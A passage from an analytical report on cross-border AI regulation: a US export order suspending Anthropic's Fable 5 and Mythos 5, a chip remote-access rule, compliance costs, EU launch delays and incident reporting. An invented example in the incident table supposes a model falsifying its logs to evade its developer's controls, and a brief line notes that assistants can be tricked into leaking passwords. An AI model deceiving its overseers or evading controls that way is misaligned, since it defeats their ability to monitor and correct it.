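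Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that BIS uses such letters fairly regularly against particular buyers of chips and chipmaking equipment, but considers the breadth of this one unprecedented. That looks like the order's weakest point. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That worry could justify keeping Mythos from suspected Chinese or Russian agents, but it is much harder to see how it justified a ban on every Canadian.

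The only known lawsuit by a customer arose because Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises its claims that the order exceeded three laws: the 2018 Act, a law on economic emergencies, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. The last claim faced an extra obstacle because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

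Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on whether the government may control access to a model this way, so a customer affected by another order would have to litigate the question from the start.

### The November rule on remote computing

The rule that BIS brought into force on 19 November 2026 controls access to chips, rather than to a model as the June order did. Companies based in China already needed a licence to buy the most advanced American AI chips, even for their offices elsewhere, but they could apparently rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how data centres were built in Southeast Asia partly to serve these companies.

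Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to a foreign data centre if they know the data centre gives certain companies more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia. A supplier also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the data centre provides such access.

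The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's peak speed adjusted for arithmetic precision. An Nvidia H100 counts for 15,832 units, so 758 of them exceed the limit. Running at 40 percent of peak speed for a year, they would perform about 9.5×10^24 FLOP, just under the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. At that rate, they would need more than ten years to reach the American states' threshold.

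BIS adds up the capacity that all covered customers receive, including across data centres that share work. A provider that rents 400 H100s in Mumbai to a Chinese retailer and 400 in Frankfurt to a Chinese carmaker is over the limit if it runs the two sites as one system, but not if the sites are separate.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. A provider that starts within the limit and later rents more capacity to Chinese companies needs a licence for the change of use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were over the limit before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* wrongly describes this period as a delay in the whole rule. BIS will decide applications case by case,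 and Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows what happens to an operator still waiting when the 90 days run out.

BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already forbade unlicensed chip exports to a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of its computing power. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia told data centre operators in November that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. A centre with 10,000 H100s could meet that requirement while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, but that would be more than six times the new rule's limit.

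The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because their chips have not left the country. Under this rule, a Chinese company could therefore rent capacity in Virginia without a licence, but would need one to rent it in Mumbai. American authorities can supervise a data centre in Virginia directly, which makes the omission more understandable, but companies could still use it to avoid the licence requirement.

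WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) casts doubt on whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule, given the 2009 opinion and the unpassed Remote Access Security Act. The rule still seems to have a stronger legal basis than the June order, because the chips are exported physical goods and the United States has long attached conditions to how buyers use such goods.

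### Customer checks in Mumbai and Frankfurt

American cloud providers get no exemption for their foreign data centres. Before selling chips to a data centre, a supplier is supposed to obtain information about how the operator checks its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the operator does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. An operator in Frankfurt that shares no customer records may therefore struggle to buy chips.

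The following invented customers show where the checks are easy and where they are not.

| Customer renting chips in Mumbai or Frankfurt | Does its use count towards the limit? |
|---|---|
| Indian subsidiary of a Chinese phone maker | Yes, because of its ultimate parent |
| French start-up with a 15 percent Chinese shareholder | Probably not, but the checks must find the shareholder |
| German bank that employs Chinese engineers | No |
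| Singaporean firm that trains a model for a Chinese company | Yes, as indirect access |
| Chinese shop that only runs product recommendations | No, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS |

Law firms describe the second case in different ways. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies owned or controlled by people in covered countries, while the licence test quoted in National Law Review refers only to headquarters. A cautious provider will ask BIS when a company has a controlling Chinese shareholder.

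The Singaporean case is the hardest to detect. Jones Day says the rule also applies when a customer uses rented chips to train or supply models for covered companies, so a cloud provider also has to ask an AI lab about the lab's customers. The provider could put a promise in the contract, but it cannot easily see who uses the lab's API.

In India these checks partly duplicate existing ones. CERT-In's 2022 directions already require cloud providers to record their customers' ownership pattern, validated names and reasons for renting, so one sign-up form can collect the information for both governments. Under CERT-In's directions, the provider keeps the records, which are available to Indian authorities, while under the US rules a chip supplier must be able to show BIS information about the provider's checks.

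In the EU, information about a company's ownership is mostly not personal data, but the names of individual shareholders are. Those names have been harder to look up since 2022, when the EU's top court struck down general public access to registers of companies' real owners. A provider could send its supplier a description of its checks and the total capacity that covered companies use, without its customer list. BIS has not made clear whether such a summary would be enough, and European providers have good reason to ask before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

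A provider in the EU or India can comply with the American rule without breaking local law as long as it can share information in this limited form. It may still have to renegotiate confidentiality clauses, and it will lose customers who refuse to disclose their owners.

### Sorting people by nationality

The June order would have required a different and far more intrusive check because it applied to individuals. Geoblocking would not have helped, since the order allowed an American in Delhi to use Fable but barred an Indian in Boston from using it.

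A lab would have to ask each user for a passport or similar document, confirm that it belongs to them, and decide how to treat dual nationals and permanent residents. It would also need to prevent account sharing. For business customers, it would depend on employers to vouch for each employee and contractor. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the controls would have to cover API calls, internal tools, and autonomous agents that send requests to the model without anyone logging in.

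If 60 million foreign nationals tried to use a model and the check wrongly accepted one in a thousand, 60,000 people would get unlicensed access. US export law allows civil penalties even for unintentional violations. Anthropic's decision to turn the models off for everyone was costly but legally sensible. With several weeks' notice, the company might have restored service first to businesses that could verify their staff.

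EU law would also restrict nationality checks. As with warrants, an American order is not by itself a legal basis for processing personal data under the GDPR, so a lab would need another basis for demanding passports. It could claim a legitimate interest in avoiding American penalties, but should then keep only the result of the check and delete the document. Software that matches a face to a passport photo processes biometric data, which normally requires the user's explicit consent.

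Discrimination law is the more serious obstacle. The EU's 2018 regulation on geoblocking forbids many online services, including cloud services, to give customers in the EU different access because of their nationality. It makes an exception where EU law or a member state's law requires the difference, but not where American law does. A lab that let an American living in Paris use a model but refused a French neighbour would probably break the regulation. Withdrawing the model from the whole EU would be legally safer because it would treat both customers alike. But if a lab wants to keep serving Americans in Europe, American law and the regulation conflict.

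Indian law is more permissive. The constitutional ban on discrimination mainly binds the state, and no general statute stops a private company from refusing customers because of their citizenship. From May 2027, the data-protection law will require consent for most processing of this kind, and the lab will have to explain why it wants the document. The law's exceptions for legal duties mainly cover duties under Indian law, so an American licence requirement would probably not remove the need for consent.

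Contracts determine who bears the loss when a model becomes unavailable. AI providers commonly reserve the right to suspend a service if the law requires it. Legion, which claimed a contractual right to use Fable, sued the government but not Anthropic. An Indian outsourcing firm that has promised a British client a tool built on Fable needs a similar suspension clause in its contract with that client. In the EU, consumers may be entitled to a price reduction or to end the contract if a digital service they paid for stops working as agreed, whoever caused the problem.

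### How India and Europe reacted

India's government asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy and recommend how to become more self-reliant. Kumar (2026), in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, relays a report that the government also wants more data centres so that processing stays in India. Niti Aayog's recommendations could expand the IndiaAI Mission, which began in 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees and had gathered more than 38,000 GPUs by June 2026.

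Those data centres would help with only part of the problem. An Indian data centre cannot run Fable if Anthropic is not allowed to supply it, and the leading AI chips are American designs subject to export controls. The November rule requires a licence for nearly every shipment of advanced chips to five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). India is not one of them, but the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Open-weight models protect Indian users better against a sudden order, because nobody can switch off a copy already running on their own machines, but those users would have to accept a model some months behind the best American ones.

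Sobhan reports that some lawmakers in Europe described the American power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI supply. But a sovereign cloud run by a European company would have the same weakness as the Indian data centres if it depended on an American lab for the model.

The order was meant to reduce the danger from the models, but it also disrupted allied security work. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web.

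Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity to the US government may also worry foreign customers. The company required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days to investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards. If it reported a suspected attacker in Germany, the GDPR would require it to justify sending that person's data, as it would if the company were responding to an American warrant. Most customers will never be the subject of such a report, but a ministry or a defence supplier may not want to take the risk.

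### Security gains and trust in supply

The June order helped American security by extracting three commitments from Anthropic and showing other labs that the government could act within a day. It is much less clear whether the order prevented any attacks. If Anthropic was right that other public models had the same capability, an attacker could have switched to one of them, while defenders lost their best tool. If the government had evidence that Fable was more dangerous than its rivals, the pause may have been worth the disruption. The public record is not enough to settle this, although the order's withdrawal after 18 days suggests that officials thought the remaining risk was manageable.

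The November rule is easier to justify. Training a large model takes thousands of chips for months, so limiting access to chips is a real obstacle for a Chinese developer, while most European and Indian customers will only have to fill in a longer form. The developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers. Spreading one training run across them would be slow and difficult, but running a finished model for customers that way is fairly easy. The rule should therefore hinder training more than everyday use. Its effect will also depend on enforcement by a bureau that, according to S&P Global, was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

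Foreign customers can also learn more from the November rule than from the Fable 5 directive. A provider in Frankfurt can read the rule, count its chips and apply for a licence, but nobody outside the government could have predicted that Fable 5 would need one. Just Security warned that private, one-off directives leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Publishing criteria and giving a short notice period for models already on sale would have little downside for the government in most cases, and would let a bank in Mumbai judge how likely it is to lose the model it uses.

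## One global product, regional versions or withdrawal, and what each costs

A company that sells an AI product worldwide can respond to one market's rule by following it everywhere, building a separate version for that market, or keeping the product out of it. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone because the June export order left it no time for anything else, but companies usually have months to compare the costs of these options.

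Following the strictest rule everywhere costs whatever the product loses in markets without that rule. A regional version costs money to build and maintain. Withdrawing from a market forfeits the profit from it, and delaying a launch there forfeits part of that profit.

### How the cheapest option changes

The numbers in this example are invented. A company makes $1 billion a year in profit from an AI assistant: $695 million in the United States, $300 million in the EU and $5 million in India. A new rule requires a restriction that makes the assistant less useful and cuts profit by 2 percent in every market where the restriction applies. Each separate version costs $8 million a year to build and maintain. The totals below include the 2 percent lost in the markets that have the rule.

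| Who requires a restriction | One global version | Regional versions | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU only | $20 million | $14 million | $300 million |
| India only | $20 million | $8.1 million | $5 million |
| EU and US, the same one | $20 million | $27.9 million | $995 million |
| EU and US, a different one each | $40 million | $35.9 million | $995 million |

When only the EU has the rule, an EU version saves the company $6 million compared with restricting everyone. Its profit in India is too small to pay for an Indian version, so on these numbers the company would leave India. It would stay if that profit were above about $8.2 million a year.

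If the EU and the United States require the same restriction, one global version is cheapest because India is the only market where the product would be restricted unnecessarily. If they require different restrictions, a global product has to apply both everywhere, so separate versions are cheaper.

The costs of complying with separate rules also add up within one market. Suppose Indian profit grew to $20 million. Meeting one rule with an Indian version would cost $8.4 million, made up of $8 million of work and 2 percent of profit, and the company would still make money in India. Three such rules would cost $25.2 million, which is more than the profit, so leaving would be cheaper.

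The comparison looks very different for rules about training. If an EU version required a second model costing $200 million, the company would instead restrict the product everywhere, at a cost of $20 million. There is little reason to have a regional process for safety documents, because writing a model report does not make the product worse for anyone.

The example counts only current profit, which probably makes withdrawal from India look too attractive. India has many users who pay little today, and a company that leaves may find it hard to win them back from a rival. Withdrawing one feature costs much less than withdrawing a whole product, because someone in Paris who can't use a phone's new assistant may well buy the phone anyway.

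### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' habit of following EU rules in places where those rules have no legal force. Bradford predicts this when five conditions hold. The EU market must be too valuable to leave, its regulators must be able to enforce their rules, and those rules must be stricter than other countries'. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as sales to consumers. Splitting the product into versions must be impractical or too expensive.

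The last condition fails in the first row of the table, where an EU version is cheap, but holds if the company would have to train a second model. The theory therefore predicts that EU rules on training will spread much further than EU rules on labels or individual features.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a global firm complies with the strictest regime and then lobbies other governments to converge on it, so that its compliance spending becomes a barrier to competitors. EU law can also spread when legislatures borrow from it. India's data-protection law takes some of its vocabulary from the European model, but less of its structure.

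The recent evidence for a Brussels effect in AI is mixed. Both the EU and California require safety frameworks, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes, but leading labs were writing them before either law did. Twenty AI companies had already signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that the state bills that became law were the moderate ones that mirrored industry practice. Lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento seem to have copied the labs at least as much as the labs followed EU rules.

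Companies often choose regional versions for individual features. PPC Land reports that OpenAI turned on advertising in ChatGPT in 31 European countries on 24 August 2026, six months after the American launch. According to Notebookcheck, the ads were not personalised at launch in the EU and its closest neighbours, so users had nothing to consent to. OpenAI did not apply the same limit in the United States. X also created a regional version by geoblocking some of Grok's image editing.

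Even a training rule can stay regional if it protects particular people. In 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on European users' Facebook and Instagram posts but did not change its use of other people's posts. A rule about whose data a company may use is easier to confine to one region than a rule about how it must build the model.

Critics of Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) object to more than its predictions. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that the theory began as a description and became a claim that Europe's rules deserve to govern everyone. The criticism of that inference is fair, whether or not Bradford makes it, because a company that follows an EU rule in Brazil has shown only that doing so was cheaper than the alternatives.

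### How often Europe gets models late

The best count of delayed and withheld releases comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for Britain was 7 percent. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at about 26 percent of its releases.

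Only one of the delays made the EU wait for the top-ranked model. Anthropic brought the web version of Claude 3 Opus to Europe 71 days late, though European developers could use the model through the API from the first day.

GovAI tentatively judged from public sources that regulation was the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays, a total that appears to count the EU and Britain separately. Nine others had different main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection was the main regulatory obstacle, particularly the use of personal data in training. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than text models.

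Britain's data-protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, but the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, the EU could reduce delays by issuing guidance sooner, without weakening the law.

Delays have also become less common. GovAI found none among models released publicly in the first five months of 2026, although companies gave some specialised models only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national-security controls may now be the greater barrier to European access.

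GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. This is only weak evidence that the Act is harmless, because its duties for general-purpose models applied for just ten months of the study period and the AI Office could not yet enforce them. The study also covers only models, not withheld features, which European customers may notice most.

### Delays under privacy law

Meta's chatbot is the clearest privacy case. In June 2024 Meta halted the chatbot's European launch during talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company for the EU. The regulator welcomed Meta's decision to pause training on adults' public posts, according to Tech Monitor. Meta argued that its models needed such posts to reflect Europe's languages, geography and culture.

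The chatbot reached Europe in March 2025, 18 months after its American launch. Meta said then that it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data. The regulator had objected to a way of training, and Meta had held back the launch in response. That Meta could offer the product without training on the disputed posts suggests that the delay was partly a commercial choice.

Meta has also excluded Europeans through its licences. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta released Llama 4 everywhere except Europe in April 2025. More precisely, the licence gave no rights to people living or companies based in the EU, but it let Europeans use products that others had built on the model. A French start-up therefore could not build an app with Llama 4, but its customers could legally use one built by an American competitor.

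The AI Act's duties for models like Llama 4 did not begin until August 2025, so Llama 4 could not have broken them in April. Meta may still have been avoiding the upcoming duties. When it announced in 2024 that it would withhold its image-handling models, it blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, an explanation too vague to tie the decision to one law.

Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, launched in Europe nine months later than in the United States and at first in only eight member states, TechRepublic reports. OpenAI launched Dots, an agent that carries out tasks on its own virtual computer, in September 2026. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that Dots has since reached Britain, Switzerland and the EU, but that only US-based Plus subscribers can use ChatGPT Wallet to authorise its purchases. The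 later European launch of Dots may have had a legal cause, or OpenAI may simply have chosen to stage the rollout that way.

### Siri AI and competition law

Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, is the most prominent product that Europeans lack today. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) attributes the delay to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple says regulators' reading of the law would force it to let any competing assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched, without adequate protection. Apple proposed letting other assistants use the same features through an intermediary called Trusted System Agent. It wanted to launch Siri AI while phasing in the intermediary over 18 months.

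The European Commission describes the same proposal as a request for an 18-month exemption. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that nothing in the DMA prevents the company from introducing new products, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Regnier said no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users during those 18 months.

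The DMA allows the launch only on a condition that Apple is unwilling to meet. Apple's security worry is real, because attackers can trick an assistant with access to a whole phone into giving away passwords or photos. Apple also profits if no rival assistant on the iPhone can match its own, which is the kind of advantage the DMA is meant to remove.

Europeans can use Siri AI on Macs and on Apple's Vision Pro headset, where the GDPR and the AI Act apply just as they do on iPhones. The DMA's duties apply to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to the Mac's, which suggests that the DMA is the law behind Siri AI's limited availability. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* mentions the AI Act's transparency rules in covering the dispute, but those rules cannot explain why the Mac version is allowed.

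Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones in early December, according to Actualidad iPhone's *Siri AI*. Apple says it is still negotiating and has given no date.

### Law, caution or protest?

Many European policymakers suspect that companies delay products to turn customers against the rules, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. According to SMARTmania's *Těšíte se na Siri AI?*, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thinks Apple is using Siri AI this way. Bill Echikson of the Digital Innovation Initiative told Fortune (2025) that uncertainty, especially about fines, was the main reason for delays, but that companies might also be making a political point.

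Uncertainty and protest can coexist as motives, and a company would rarely admit to protest. GovAI's figures fit uncertainty better in general. The labs still complain about European rules in 2026, but they have stopped releasing models late in Europe, as one would expect if regulators had answered the main questions and the European market had become more valuable. Protest would be a more plausible motive for Siri AI, because Apple loses little by holding back a free feature of a phone it still sells.

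GovAI did not study India, and the documented Indian cases are smaller. In a March 2024 advisory, MeitY told platforms to get permission before releasing insufficiently tested AI models, but it dropped that requirement two weeks later. Google limited Gemini's answers about elections in India the same month, but it did the same in other countries, so Indian law was probably not the main reason. Apple included India in its December test of Siri AI on the HomePod mini speaker but left out the EU.

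### What compliance costs

Two estimates cover the duties of frontier developers. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. Rinehart wrote *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank critical of such laws. The table also includes two official estimates for other kinds of AI rules, one from the European Commission, as quoted by The Future Society, and one from California, as quoted by AEI.

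| Estimate | Rules | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Draft EU rules for general-purpose models | Salaries, expert interviews, other industries' costs | 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the investment in a model |
| Rinehart | New York's frontier bill before amendment | Language models' estimates of working hours | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in year one, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
| European Commission, 2021 | EU rules for high-risk systems | Impact assessment | About €330,000 for quality management, plus €20,000 to €30,000 for documentation |
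| California | State rules on automated decisions | Estimated programming hours | $21,874 to $32,810 per business in year one |

Of the four, The Future Society's estimate comes closest to the extra cost for a careful lab. It left out the testing that labs already did and added a team of five people for three months, at San Francisco salaries, and a second outside evaluation in case the model failed the first. The total was about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and about €1.4 million at 10^26 FLOP. As a percentage of training cost, the total falls with model size because a larger model costs far more to train but about the same to document.

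The Future Society called its figures an upper bound because it used the strictest draft of the law then under negotiation. That seems too confident, because the figures predate the Code of Practice, which provides for regular updates to model reports and free access for independent evaluators. But even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would still be only 0.7 percent of the investment in a model at 10^26 FLOP.

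A delayed launch could cost much more than the paperwork. If outside testing caused a four-week delay to a product that would earn $5 million a day, the company would postpone $140 million in sales. A lab can avoid most of this delay by testing while it finishes the model, so the cost depends heavily on planning. None of the four estimates includes the cost of delay.

Rinehart's hours cover all compliance work, including work a careful lab would do anyway. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law is, but it may be due more to the method, which was to have several language models read the bill and estimate the hours. New York also removed the bill's audit requirement before it became law. Even with these weaknesses, the estimate, which comes from a critic of the bill, is less than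 the work of two full-time employees.

Other work supports the view that large labs already do much of what the rules require. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, searched more than a dozen companies' published documents and found precedents for measures in a draft of the safety chapter. A precedent at one lab does not show that its competitors do the same. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged even the most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies.

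Much larger cost estimates are usually for other kinds of AI systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that the AI Act could cost up to €400,000, or up to 17 percent of development costs. Both come from studies of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and the 17 percent figure is for a company with no quality-management system.

The EU's promised savings are also hard to apply to frontier labs. In November 2025 the European Commission said its digital simplification package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package also covers data protection, cookies and cybersecurity, and its delay to the high-risk rules does not change labs' duties for general-purpose models.

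### Fees and smaller firms

If New York's regulator spent $5 million a year on its programme and ten large developers split the cost equally, each would owe $500,000. That hypothetical fee is comparable to Rinehart's estimate for the whole first year of compliance, so the fee may be one of the larger costs. Gluck notes that a privately owned company also has to list everyone who has held at least 5 percent of it over the past five years. A company that failed to file for a full year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, on top of the unpaid fee.

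Fixed costs weigh more on small companies. A compliance process that costs $1.5 million a year takes 3 percent of revenue at a company with $50 million in sales, but less than 0.01 percent at one with $20 billion. The American states' revenue test spares small developers most of this burden, while the EU's Code only lets them provide less detail.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) says that a patchwork of state rules burdens small firms most. Yet its *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) criticised both states for concentrating on large developers, because small ones can build risky models too. CCIA may be right about the risk, but extending the full duties to small developers would create the burden it warns about.

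### Penalties for a company with $20 billion in revenue

A company weighing up whether to comply also considers what it would pay if it didn't.

| Law | Highest penalty | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | $600 million | 3 percent |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005 percent |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | 0.005 percent, then 0.015 percent |
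| India's Information Technology Act | Loss of safe harbour | No fixed amount |

A company would need 600 violations in California, or about 200 in New York, to owe as much as the maximum EU fine. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's cap as $1 million per violation, but Gluck's comparison of the two laws shows that this cap applies only to the first violation.

How a court counts violations could change these totals considerably. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework under California law. A skipped test might be one violation, or one for every model the company released without it. New York's attorney general can also ask for a court order to stop the conduct, which could matter more to a company this size than $3 million.

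In the EU, too, the company could lose more from an order to withdraw its models than from a fine. If it earned a quarter of its revenue there, the order could cost it up to $5 billion a year. Such an order is unlikely except in an extreme case, and the Commission has been slow to impose fines under its other digital laws. But even a 2 percent chance of the maximum fine would mean an expected loss of $12 million, far more than the staff costs of compliance.

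Other EU laws allow higher fines than the AI Act's rules for models. This company's maximum fine under the GDPR would be $800 million. If it ran a platform covered by the DMA, the maximum under that law would normally be 10 percent of turnover, or $2 billion. These higher fines may help explain why the best-documented delays involve privacy and competition law.

The cost of losing safe harbour in India is harder to estimate than a fine because it would depend on how many people sued over users' posts and what courts awarded. Indian law can also hold managers personally responsible for some of a company's offences, which may worry executives more than the money. But courts decide case by case whether a company loses the protection, so one missed deadline would not expose it to claims over every post on its service.

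### Is the patchwork expensive?

Industry argues that each new law adds work even when its aims are reasonable. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm, says that companies are unsure which rules and standards to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. Companies also have to read each bill, follow its amendments and compare its definitions with those in other bills.

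CCIA's October 2025 comparison of California and New York lists several differences, including the New York bill's separate threshold for serious harm, fines of up to $30 million and duty to prevent "unreasonable" risks. Two months later, the governor signed the law with agreed amendments that adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and cut the highest fine to $3 million. These changes suggest that lobbying against a patchwork can succeed without a federal law. The main difference on CCIA's list that still affects a lab's daily work is the deadline for reporting incidents.

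A company can meet most of these duties through one process. CSIS found four measures that recur across the American and international schemes: a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A lab can therefore work to the EU's broader standard and add what each US state requires. California, for example, requires an anonymous channel through which safety staff can report dangers, with monthly updates to the person who made the report. New York's law does not require this channel, but it would not stop a company from offering it to staff there.

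Suppose that a complete process costs $1.5 million a year and that each law's own forms and extras add $200,000. Separate processes for the EU, California, New York and Illinois would cost $6.8 million a year, while one shared process would cost $2.3 million. Replacing the three state laws with one federal law would then save only another $400,000. These numbers are invented, and the Illinois audit will probably cost more than $200,000. But even if the real figures are several times higher, the total is tiny for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

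Nobody seems to have measured how much companies save by sharing a compliance process. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which combines the AI Act with two widely used voluntary standards, leaves measuring the savings to future work. It says companies can reuse evidence across all three, but warns that meeting a voluntary standard does not prove compliance with the Act. Lawyers therefore still have to check each law separately.

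The reply also applies only to safety documents. No shared process can reconcile an American warrant with the GDPR, give Apple's rivals access to the iPhone or license a newspaper archive. More states may copy the most demanding parts of existing laws. A bill in Michigan would require outside audits, as Illinois does, and if the two states set different standards for auditors, a lab could have to pay for two audits.

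## Whether safety information can be compared across jurisdictions

A lab can use one set of test results to prepare its safety documents for every government, but outsiders see only some of those documents. Customers, researchers and foreign regulators judge a model from safety signals such as model reports, incident counts, audit findings and content labels. Interpretability here means how well these outsiders can understand these signals and compare them across companies and countries. In AI research, the word usually means the study of a network's inner workings.

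### Three events in three registers

Incident counts are hard to compare across jurisdictions because each register counts different things. Suppose three things happen to one large developer that has signed the EU Code and has users in the EU, India and California.

| Invented event | EU AI Office | California | CERT-In |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
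| A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and the user dies | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| A model in internal use falsifies its logs to get around its developer's controls, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably does not count | Counts | Possibly counts |

California's definition of an incident does not cover the death because it did not result from stolen weights, a loss of control or a catastrophic risk. It does cover the falsified logs because it includes models that deceive their developers, a category the EU's definition lacks.

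If CERT-In accepted the third event as suspicious activity affecting an AI system, the totals would be two for the EU, one for California and two for India. The event counted in California is not one of the two counted in the EU.

Nobody can yet compare safety information across jurisdictions using official figures. California's emergency office will begin publishing yearly reports in 2027 that combine and anonymise the incidents reported to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The statute, as published on Counsel Stack, also bars the office from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Readers will therefore struggle to match a Californian incident with one known from elsewhere. The EU's AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish even a total number of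 incidents.

Two unofficial registers of AI incidents already produce very different counts. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports from the public, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from the news. It counted 435 in one month at the start of 2026 and had recently averaged more than 300 a month, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). At 300 a month, the monitor would count about 3,600 a year, roughly ten times the database's figure for 2025. A trend within either register may still be informative, although greater press attention could explain part of any rise.

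California may soon change which incidents it counts. In September, after the summer's hacking incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November an expert panel recommended wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the legislature agrees, the state's total will probably jump even if models become no more dangerous. California would need to publish counts under both definitions for a year or two so that readers could follow the trend. Its figures would also no longer be comparable with those of New York and Illinois, which now use the same definition as California.

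### A fuller report that few people can read

The AI Office receives each signatory's full model report in confidence, while the American public gets a shorter, redacted one. The Office can therefore compare labs in detail, but outside researchers have to rely on summaries whose contents each lab chose.

Suppose two labs both publish "the model did not reach our threshold for cyberattacks". One gave outside experts 20 days to test a version without safeguards, and the other ran its own tests for two days with the safeguards on. The EU reports would show this difference because they describe the method and include sample outputs. The public reports might not, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the two models were equally safe.

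The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. An arrangement with California would help the state's officials but not a university researcher or a hospital choosing between models.

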